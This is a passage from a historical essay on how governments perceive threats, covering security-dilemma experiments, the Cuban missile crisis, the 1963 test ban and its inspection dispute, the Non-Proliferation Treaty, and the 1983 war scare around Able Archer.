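Even there, benign pairs often failed to cooperate. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the share that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40 percent. It reached only 54 percent when each player had a two-thirds chance of being benign. When cooperating in the first round would have paid, benign players refused 43 percent of the time. In one high-trust version of the game, refusing earned them an average of 65 cents, while cooperating earned 91 cents.

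The players who refused to cooperate also judged their partners less accurately. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators, and their trust rose less than the cooperators' did after they saw a partner cooperate. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to a dangerous world. If they are right, whether two governments can reassure each other depends partly on who leads them.

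### Seeing the rival's point of view

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested a common suggestion among diplomats and scholars, that leaders would be less likely to mistake defence for aggression if they imagined the other side's position. They ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics and found security dilemma thinking in both countries, more strongly among the Chinese. Asking people to take the other country's perspective changed their policy preferences, but often made them favour escalation. According to the summary in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, perspective taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

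This makes sense if people start from different beliefs. An American who thinks China is frightened will imagine a frightened government and want to calm it, while one who thinks China is aggressive will imagine an aggressor making plans and want to be ready.

Other experiments also find that the effect of perspective taking depends on who does it. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, after telling some of them to consider the view of the Chinese or Indian leader. Many hardly changed their minds, but independents and moderate Republicans shifted a good deal. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reuses data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States and reports that perspective taking reduced support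 for escalation. This conflicts with what Kertzer and his colleagues found, which is a reason not to assume that perspective taking generally backfires.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested four other remedies on Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, about trade, about nuclear deterrence, and about each side's fear of the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the perception of threat. Jervis thought the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons could remove the security dilemma altogether, though a survey prompt is much weaker than a visible difference between forts and siege guns.

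People may be bad at guessing what frightens others. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, studied this with 839 Americans. Half rated their own reasons for finding climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, on nine kinds of harm such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed the ratings of people worried about the issue. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had given or might plausibly give, and compared the results with random guessing.

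The guessers who thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Those who did not were accurate less often than random guesses would have been, although their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random ones. They were evidently trying, but had the wrong idea of what a worried person is like. Sharing the worried people's fear mattered more than sharing their political party or ideology, and thinking about their emotions before guessing did not help. These were Americans guessing about other Americans, with no rival trying to deceive them. It is probably harder for an American official who is sure that American missiles threaten no one to work out why they alarm Moscow.

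*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, recommends that officials find out what a rival thinks through language training, study abroad and routine checks on their own assumptions. Imagining the rival's thoughts instead can make matters worse when officials already feel threatened. The Corona spy satellites are a good example of the benefit of gathering evidence about a rival.

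### What such experiments show about governments

Random assignment lets researchers establish that a prompt or a feeling of power changed people's answers, but not whether the change would last through months of briefings, arguments with colleagues and responsibility for a real decision.

Experimental evidence weakens two common objections, that leaders are unlike students or survey respondents and that groups of advisers correct individual errors. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that scholars tend to exaggerate the differences between the two groups. In three large experiments by Kertzer and his colleagues, groups showed the same hawkish biases as individuals, whether or not they had a leader and whether their members were alike or diverse. In another experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of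 an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information.

The experiments leave out organisations, which mattered a great deal in the missile gap. Every service that contributed to the August 1960 estimate belonged to the same powerful country and faced the same secretive rival, yet the air force's forecast was four times that of the army and navy. Budgets can explain that difference, whereas a general theory of how Americans perceive threats cannot. Pomeroy's theory also fits poorly with 1957, when the most alarmed Americans thought their country was about to become weaker. Psychology may better explain why Congress and the public believed the high figures than why the air force produced them.

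### A threat that governments underestimated

Famous false alarms are poor evidence that governments usually overestimate threats, because people remember them for being false. Governments have also underestimated threats, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme.

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling them but did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

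In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, and Washington raised the matter in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson was one of them until he led an investigation there in the early 1990s. It showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. The American suspicions about Sverdlovsk had also become easier to doubt because of a mistaken accusation the United States made in 1981, that the Soviet Union was supplying a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. The samples turned out to be mostly bee droppings.

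Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. They had suspected cheating, but not on that scale. Satellites had helped them count Soviet missiles but were little help here, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Many Western officials also thought that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for biological weapons, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. And because the United States had given up such weapons, no American military service could expect a high estimate of the Soviet programme to win it a new arsenal of its own.

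Some of the Soviet scientists were acting on an overestimate of the American threat. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that a secret American programme was continuing. When he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, he found the programme had ended two decades earlier.

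## The Cuban missile crisis, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two countries came close to war. By the following August they had agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals and, together with Britain, had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fear from the crisis explains most of the hotline agreement. The three governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, however, and fear of fallout and of a nuclear-armed China did at least as much as the crisis to bring it about. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of the fear that new nuclear rivals would emerge.

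### What Khrushchev and Kennedy feared

On 21 May 1962, Khrushchev presented the Soviet leadership with his plan to put missiles in Cuba. The meeting notes, in Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), record that he wanted to help Cuba "remain firm" and also called the missiles "an offensive policy".

Khrushchev's fear for Cuba was reasonable. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and was still plotting to assassinate Fidel Castro. The missile balance also worried him. American officials had announced in October 1961 that the missile gap was in their favour, and a year later the United States had about 200 ICBMs against a few dozen Soviet ones. It had also put shorter-range missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet Union. He had plenty of missiles that could reach Western Europe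 but not America, and moving some to Cuba was a quick way to make up part of the difference.

Air Force Magazine (2012) puts more weight on Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak and would back down. That belief fits the deterrence model, while his worry about Cuba and the missile balance fits the spiral model. He probably acted on both, since a leader who thinks his side is militarily weaker may still expect his opponent to back down.

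Kennedy's first fear was partly political. McNamara thought the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, although the Joint Chiefs disagreed. But Kennedy had written after the Bay of Pigs that he doubted his presidency could survive another such catastrophe. According to Prologue Magazine, his advisers rejected outright the option of accepting the missiles.

As the crisis went on, Kennedy and Khrushchev became more afraid of war. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at "between one out of three and even", according to the Belfer Center. Castro wrote to Khrushchev that an invasion of Cuba was imminent and that the Soviets should fire their missiles if it came. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October that he had been aghast at the proposal, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). By then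 he had agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba in return for a public American promise not to invade the island and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The danger was greater than Kennedy knew. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*, 158 Soviet nuclear warheads were already in Cuba, nearly 100 of them for short-range weapons that Soviet troops would probably have used against an American landing. Kennedy's military advisers did not know this when they recommended an invasion.

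Many officials nevertheless saw the crisis as a reason to arm. About two weeks after it ended, a Pentagon study concluded that the threat of serious military action had made the Soviets back down. Its writers did not know about the deal over Turkey, which only a few White House aides had heard of. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

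### The hotline

The hotline has the clearest connection to the crisis. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and two days later the Soviets broadcast his acceptance on Moscow radio to save time. Diplomats had discussed a direct line before the crisis, but now both governments had seen why they needed one. They signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

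The line connected teleprinters, not telephones, so that translators could work from exact words. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio link through Tangier served as a backup. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the United States used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misjudging American actions.

The hotline was a confidence-building measure and limited no weapons. It was easy to agree on because it exposed no secrets, it cost little, and neither side could gain an advantage by breaking the agreement.

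### Fallout and the baby teeth

The campaign against nuclear testing began in 1954, after Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. The 15-megaton explosion was almost double what the bomb's designers expected, and it contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew later died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

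Much of the public's worry was about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth, eventually gathering about 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much as those born in 1950. Few parents could judge an estimate of Soviet missiles, but they could understand a measurement taken from their own children's teeth.

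The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests were harming anyone, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. That is a small share of all cancer deaths over the period, but the public was closer to the truth than the commission. People feared the technology itself, since American fallout was as harmful as Soviet fallout.

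Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the country could lose its major allies if it refused to limit testing. That March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, and in August Eisenhower offered to do the same for a year while the three nuclear powers negotiated. All three stopped testing after a final burst of tests.

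Public fear of fallout could start a pause in nuclear testing but not sustain it. In the summer of 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over West Berlin, and on 1 September the Soviet Union resumed testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations. The two countries exploded more than 200 nuclear devices in 1961 and 1962, including a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons. The Berlin crisis also made people afraid of nuclear war, yet it led to more testing, so fear alone cannot explain why the Cuban missile crisis led to less.

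### Three inspections or seven

A ban on all tests needed a way to detect underground explosions. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But scientists could not always tell a test from an earthquake using instruments alone, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites each year. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough (LBJ Presidential Library, *Comprehensive Test Ban*, 2025).

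At first the Americans usually demanded 20 inspections a year, to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies that they expected about 100 tremors. The table shows the chance that inspectors choosing sites at random would visit the site of at least one test if ten of the 100 tremors were hidden Soviet tests. It also shows the chance if there were only 40 unidentified tremors, including the ten tests.

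| Inspections a year | 100 unidentified tremors | 40 unidentified tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 59% |
| 7 | 53% | 89% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99% |

Three inspections among 40 tremors would therefore be more useful than seven among 100. (Real inspectors could have used intelligence to choose better sites, though they might also have visited the right place and found nothing.) The number of earthquakes mattered, and late in 1958 US Air Force analysts told the government that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed. The Soviets rightly disputed this, but the work was so secret that it took several years to find the mistake.

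As the estimates fell, the United States reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections, and by early 1963 to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from seismologists. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it would accept.

Khrushchev thought that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. His suspicion had some basis, because at a closed White House meeting in January 1959 Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way of getting qualified observers into the Soviet Union. The KGB had also just caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West detailed information about Soviet missiles. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". The same dispute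 over inspection had arisen in 1946.

In January 1963 Kennedy authorised his negotiator to accept five inspections, a compromise between the American figure of seven and the Soviet figure of three, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three. Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number would have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. The Joint Chiefs wanted to continue testing, and their opposition could have defeated a total ban in the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes.

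### Why a partial ban was possible in 1963

A ban that allowed underground tests avoided the argument over inspection, because each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, space and the sea from outside the other's territory. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one in September 1961. In August 1962 the American and British governments presented a full draft covering all three environments. The solution was therefore available two months before the Cuban crisis, but Khrushchev accepted it only afterwards.

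The crisis probably helped bring about the test ban. Burr and Montford say that it made both sides more eager for progress, and at the end of 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting a few inspections. But talks in January 1963 failed, and in March Khrushchev refused to add a single inspection to his offer. He endorsed the partial ban only on 2 July, eight months after the crisis. Secret letters and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June had made agreement easier.

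The Soviet quarrel with China explains the timing better. Chinese and Soviet delegations were arguing bitterly in Moscow that July, while the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, was there to discuss the test ban. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to expose China as the one country refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject". The treaty could embarrass China only because so many people were afraid of fallout. Soviet officials also hoped a ban would make it harder for West Germany to get nuclear weapons.

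Kennedy was at least as worried about China. His advisers considered military action against its nuclear programme, and Harriman had instructions to find out whether the Soviets might join in. Khrushchev showed no interest. Kennedy also had a military reason to sign. McNamara had told him in 1962 that the United States was ahead in designing small, powerful warheads and could keep testing under a partial ban without worrying about Soviet cheating underground.

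The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The dispute over inspections explains why the ban was only partial, fear of fallout explains which tests it covered, and China helps to explain why Khrushchev agreed that summer. The Cuban crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to try again, but they might well have signed a similar treaty without it.

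### What the treaty changed

The treaty was a success for public health. The American, Soviet and British governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, and strontium-90 fallout dropped steeply after 1963. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests up to 1980, and France carried out dozens in the South Pacific. Some American and Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) found that the two governments avoided criticising each other for it in public.

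As a limit on the arms race the treaty did little.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests up to the end of 1963 | about 350 | about 220 |
| Tests from 1964 on | about 680 | about 495 |
| Warheads in 1962 | about 25,500 | about 3,300 |
| Warheads at their peak | about 31,300 (1967) | about 40,000 (1986) |

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing the test ban treaty. The treaty ruled out explosions as large as the Soviet 50-megaton test, but allowed almost all the tests that weapons designers needed. The Joint Chiefs had supported it on condition that the United States keep up a strong underground testing programme and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. That readiness alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993.

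The treaty also removed much of the public pressure for a wider ban. Most protesters had been afraid of fallout, and they had less to fear once the tests moved underground, even though the bombs were as dangerous as before.

Khrushchev's retreat from Cuba also gave his generals and successors another argument for the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, though new models were already in development before the crisis. By the late 1960s the two governments could communicate faster in an emergency than in 1962, but each could also do the other far more damage.

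### Fear of twenty-five nuclear powers

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He had no particular enemy in mind, and many of the most likely candidates were American allies or neutral countries.

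The Soviet Union also feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, so the superpowers could cooperate to prevent it. Ireland had proposed an agreement to stop the spread in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. After the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, which reported in January 1965 that further spread would threaten American security and recommended a much stronger effort to prevent it. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a fleet carrying nuclear missiles under the joint control of NATO members, including West Germany. The United States hoped the fleet would satisfy any West German wish for nuclear weapons, while the Soviets saw it as a step towards a West German bomb. Once the United States had dropped the plan, the two governments could present identical draft treaties in August 1967.

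The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It defined nuclear powers as countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, a promise that many of the other members later considered broken.

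The superpowers could agree on inspection this time because the inspectors would go to other countries, and neither superpower had to open its own weapons plants or give up any bombs. For a country without nuclear weapons, the treaty was closer to the stag hunt described in the first section. Many such countries could do without a bomb if their neighbours did too, and inspection gave them a reason to expect that their neighbours would.

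### How much of the difference the treaty explains

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's forecast was far too high, but the treaty was not the only reason. He had feared that there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and that year there were six, counting Israel, which had probably built its first weapons by then. The treaty came into force only that year, so it can explain little of the difference, except where countries held back because they expected it.

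The forecast was also too high to begin with. It nearly assumed that every country able to build a bomb would do so, much as American analysts had once assumed that the Soviet Union would build every missile its factories could produce. McNamara had told Kennedy a month earlier that such an outcome was unlikely, because the programmes were expensive and would attract international pressure. Kennedy did qualify his figures with the words "unless we are successful", so the forecast was a warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed.

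The treaty's effect after 1970 is hard to estimate because countries chose whether to join. Many that joined early had little interest in a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 statistical study, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than they would have been outside the treaty. Their method depends on estimating how much each country wanted a bomb beforehand, which governments usually hide.

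Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every government from pursuing nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Some countries gave up weapons or programmes largely for reasons other than the treaty. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around the end of the Cold War and joined the treaty only afterwards. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb.

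But the treaty made such pressure easier to apply. American officials could ask South Korea to join an agreement that most of the world had accepted, and South Korea ratified it in 1975. Inspectors could then look for violations, and a government caught cheating had broken its word. The treaty is probably a moderate part of why there are nine nuclear powers rather than twenty-five, and American alliances and the cost of a bomb probably explain much of the rest. In 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, told President Jimmy Carter that achieving a ban on all nuclear tests was still central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive.

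## The war scare of 1983 and the treaty of 1987

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing to win a nuclear war, and many people in the West feared nuclear weapons whoever fired them. In November 1983 some Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise, although there is little evidence that anyone in the Kremlin expected an attack that week. In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Both fears influenced the treaty, but the change of leadership in Moscow better explains its timing.

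### New missiles in Europe

From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any West European capital but not the United States. West European governments worried that an American president might not risk American cities to answer an attack confined to Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to base 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to offer talks on limiting such weapons in the meantime. It planned to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles.

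NATO considered the plan an answer to the SS-20. Soviet leaders saw a new danger, because the American missiles could hit the Soviet Union while the SS-20 could not hit America. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Leonid Brezhnev as Soviet leader in November 1982, told a West German politician in January 1983 that a Pershing II could arrive in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from the United States. According to the record in the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018), he also worried that the person at the button might be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict". He said the Soviet Union would respond by aiming more missiles at West Germany.

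Soviet planners also looked further ahead. The United States was developing missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet ones in their silos, and in March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found that Warsaw Pact officials imagined American missiles destroying most of the Soviet arsenal and the shield stopping the rest. Much of the technology did not yet exist, so this fear was about the following decade or later.

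American forces were meanwhile trying to make the Soviet Union feel vulnerable. Warships sailed close to its waters and launched aircraft that flew towards its airspace and turned back at the last minute. In the spring of 1983 three carrier groups with 40 ships rehearsed a war in the Pacific, and navy planes made a mock bombing run over a small island that the Soviet Union held and Japan claimed. A declassified history by the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, describes such actions as "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any more aircraft that crossed the border. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

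### Operation RYaN

The KGB had been looking for signs of an American attack since 1981. In May of that year Andropov, then its chairman, told its officers in Brezhnev's presence that their main task was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB told its stations in Western countries to find out where leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Most of this would have revealed little about an attack, but the instructions also covered missile depots, and watching those might have given real warning.

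RYaN was biased towards alarm. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Headquarters could therefore receive reports that seemed to confirm its fears from officers who did not share them.

Andropov's own fears are less clear. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, head of the Stasi, the East German secret police, that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. Tirpitz had hoped to use his fleet against Britain in much the same way. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he served who believed an attack could come at any moment.

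### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised requesting and sending orders to fire nuclear weapons. It took place mainly at command posts and came at the end of a series of much larger manoeuvres. In the 1983 script, Soviet troops invaded West Germany on 4 November, and from 7 to 11 November NATO fought back, first with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes.

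National Security Archive (2013) counted at least four new elements in the exercise, though defenders of the exercise have called it routine. NATO had changed its message formats, and the messages now took imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. Earlier exercises had started at general alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

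Soviet forces responded to the exercise on an unusual scale. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would fire them. According to American signals intelligence, the Soviet 4th Air Army had issued an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, told his commander that there was not enough evidence to justify raising the American alert in reply, and the exercise ended without incident.

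### How close it came to war

In May 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". Perroots came to disagree, and when he retired in January 1989 he circulated a memorandum about it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then reviewed the secret files and interviewed more than 75 officials.

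The board reported in February 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing "to preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike. It also criticised American analysts for assuming that because they knew the United States would not start a war, Soviet leaders knew it too. Acheson had made the same assumption about the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats the report as the best evidence that the danger was real. But preempting and counterattacking are very different intentions, and forces preparing only to counterattack would also have gone on alert.

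Miles objects that the board and most later writers relied on Western evidence about what Soviet leaders thought. The link between RYaN and the exercise comes from Gordievsky, who remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases, but nobody has found the telegram. RYaN was still a research project about using computers to analyse intelligence. A month before the exercise, a senior KGB officer told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had yet to be made, and its final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986.

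East German and Czechoslovak files show that military intelligence in both countries understood the exercise well. An East German report written beforehand described the script and explained that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Soviet Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its meetings of 15 and 24 November were mostly about domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the script reached the use of nuclear weapons, which suggests that the Soviets did not suspect the exercise was cover for a real attack. On 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed the alarm and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

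Perroots's memorandum appeared in an official American history in 2021 and revived the argument. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) replied that the memorandum did not prove that crews had loaded live nuclear weapons onto aircraft, and that a government expecting nuclear war would have alerted far more than a few air units. He also argues that Soviet leaders deliberately created much of the fear to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. The Kremlin adviser Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov admitted, "We scared our own people." The State Department later removed the memorandum from its history, and the National Security Archive (2025) republished it with a reply in which the CIA called the alert "a worrisome episode".

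Eastern archives have gaps as well. Andropov was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin, so he may have discussed the exercise with someone who took no minutes. The Stasi shredded many files in 1989 and kept those that made its officers look competent. Some Soviet officers may have known the exercise by another name. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev could not remember Able Archer, but he recalled the larger manoeuvres around it as the most dangerous NATO exercises. He said he had thought at the time that the United States might start a war.

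Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in November 1983 and were not about to launch one. An accident at a lower level was still possible. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA pointed out that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". Soviet commanders would then have seen real American preparations during an exercise about nuclear war, and nobody knows what they would have done.

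### The freeze

Meanwhile, a mass movement in the West was campaigning against nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed in 1980 that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying them. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly all peace groups backed the proposal, along with mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations.

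| Measure of support | Result |
|---|---|
| Vermont town meetings, March 1982 | 159 of 180 in favour |
| New York rally, 12 June 1982 | 750,000 to nearly a million people |
| State and local ballots, autumn 1982 | 10.7 million of about 18 million votes in favour (60%) |
| National polls, 1982 and 1983 | Over 70% in favour |
| House of Representatives, May 1983 | Endorsed, 278 to 149 |
| Senate, October 1983 | Rejected, 58 to 40 |

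The ballot totals come from Nuclear Watch New Mexico and the polls from Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), both sympathetic to the campaign, but support was undoubtedly broad. It is harder to tell what people meant by their support. The New Jersey question, reproduced in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, asked about a "mutual" freeze, so voters who feared the Soviet Union as much as nuclear weapons could say yes. In November 1984 Reagan, who had opposed the freeze throughout, won 49 of the 50 states against a Democrat who supported it.

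### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In the autumn of 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues gave people another reason to fear nuclear weapons. They calculated that soot from burning cities would block most sunlight, and that after a war of several thousand megatons temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons might be enough to cause such cooling if the bombs fell on cities. If they were right, a first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the victim never fired back. The finding could therefore have eased the worst Soviet fear, that the United States would attack from behind a missile shield, provided that both governments believed it.

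Sagan published his account in a popular magazine in October, two months before the paper appeared in *Science*, and critics complained that the politics had run ahead of the research. A master's thesis by Powell examines how Sagan's campaign drew on existing fears of nuclear apocalypse. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that took better account of the oceans and found much milder cooling. Studies since 2007 have again found severe and longer-lasting effects. The results depend heavily on how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, which nobody can test directly.

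On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. According to GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023), the Defense Department would help with the film only if the script made clear that the Soviets had attacked first, and the film-makers refused. Conservatives expected the film to win support for a nuclear freeze. Estimates of the audience range from over 80 million to about 100 million.

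On the evening of the broadcast, researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film. *Before and after the day after* reports that the film did not transform views on nuclear war or defence, or mobilise a new movement. The only surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan, possibly because his secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film to explain the government's policy.

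A survey taken within hours could have missed slower effects. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They measured how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. The results went against the impression left by press reports of the opinion polls. The film may have made people think more about nuclear war without changing which policy they favoured, much as the scientists' campaign of 1946 seems to have done.

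### Did Reagan change his mind?

Reagan had seen the film at a private screening on 10 October. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he recorded a sobering briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. He also wrote that day that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. In his memoirs he wrote that it was that autumn that he realised many Soviet officials feared an American first strike.

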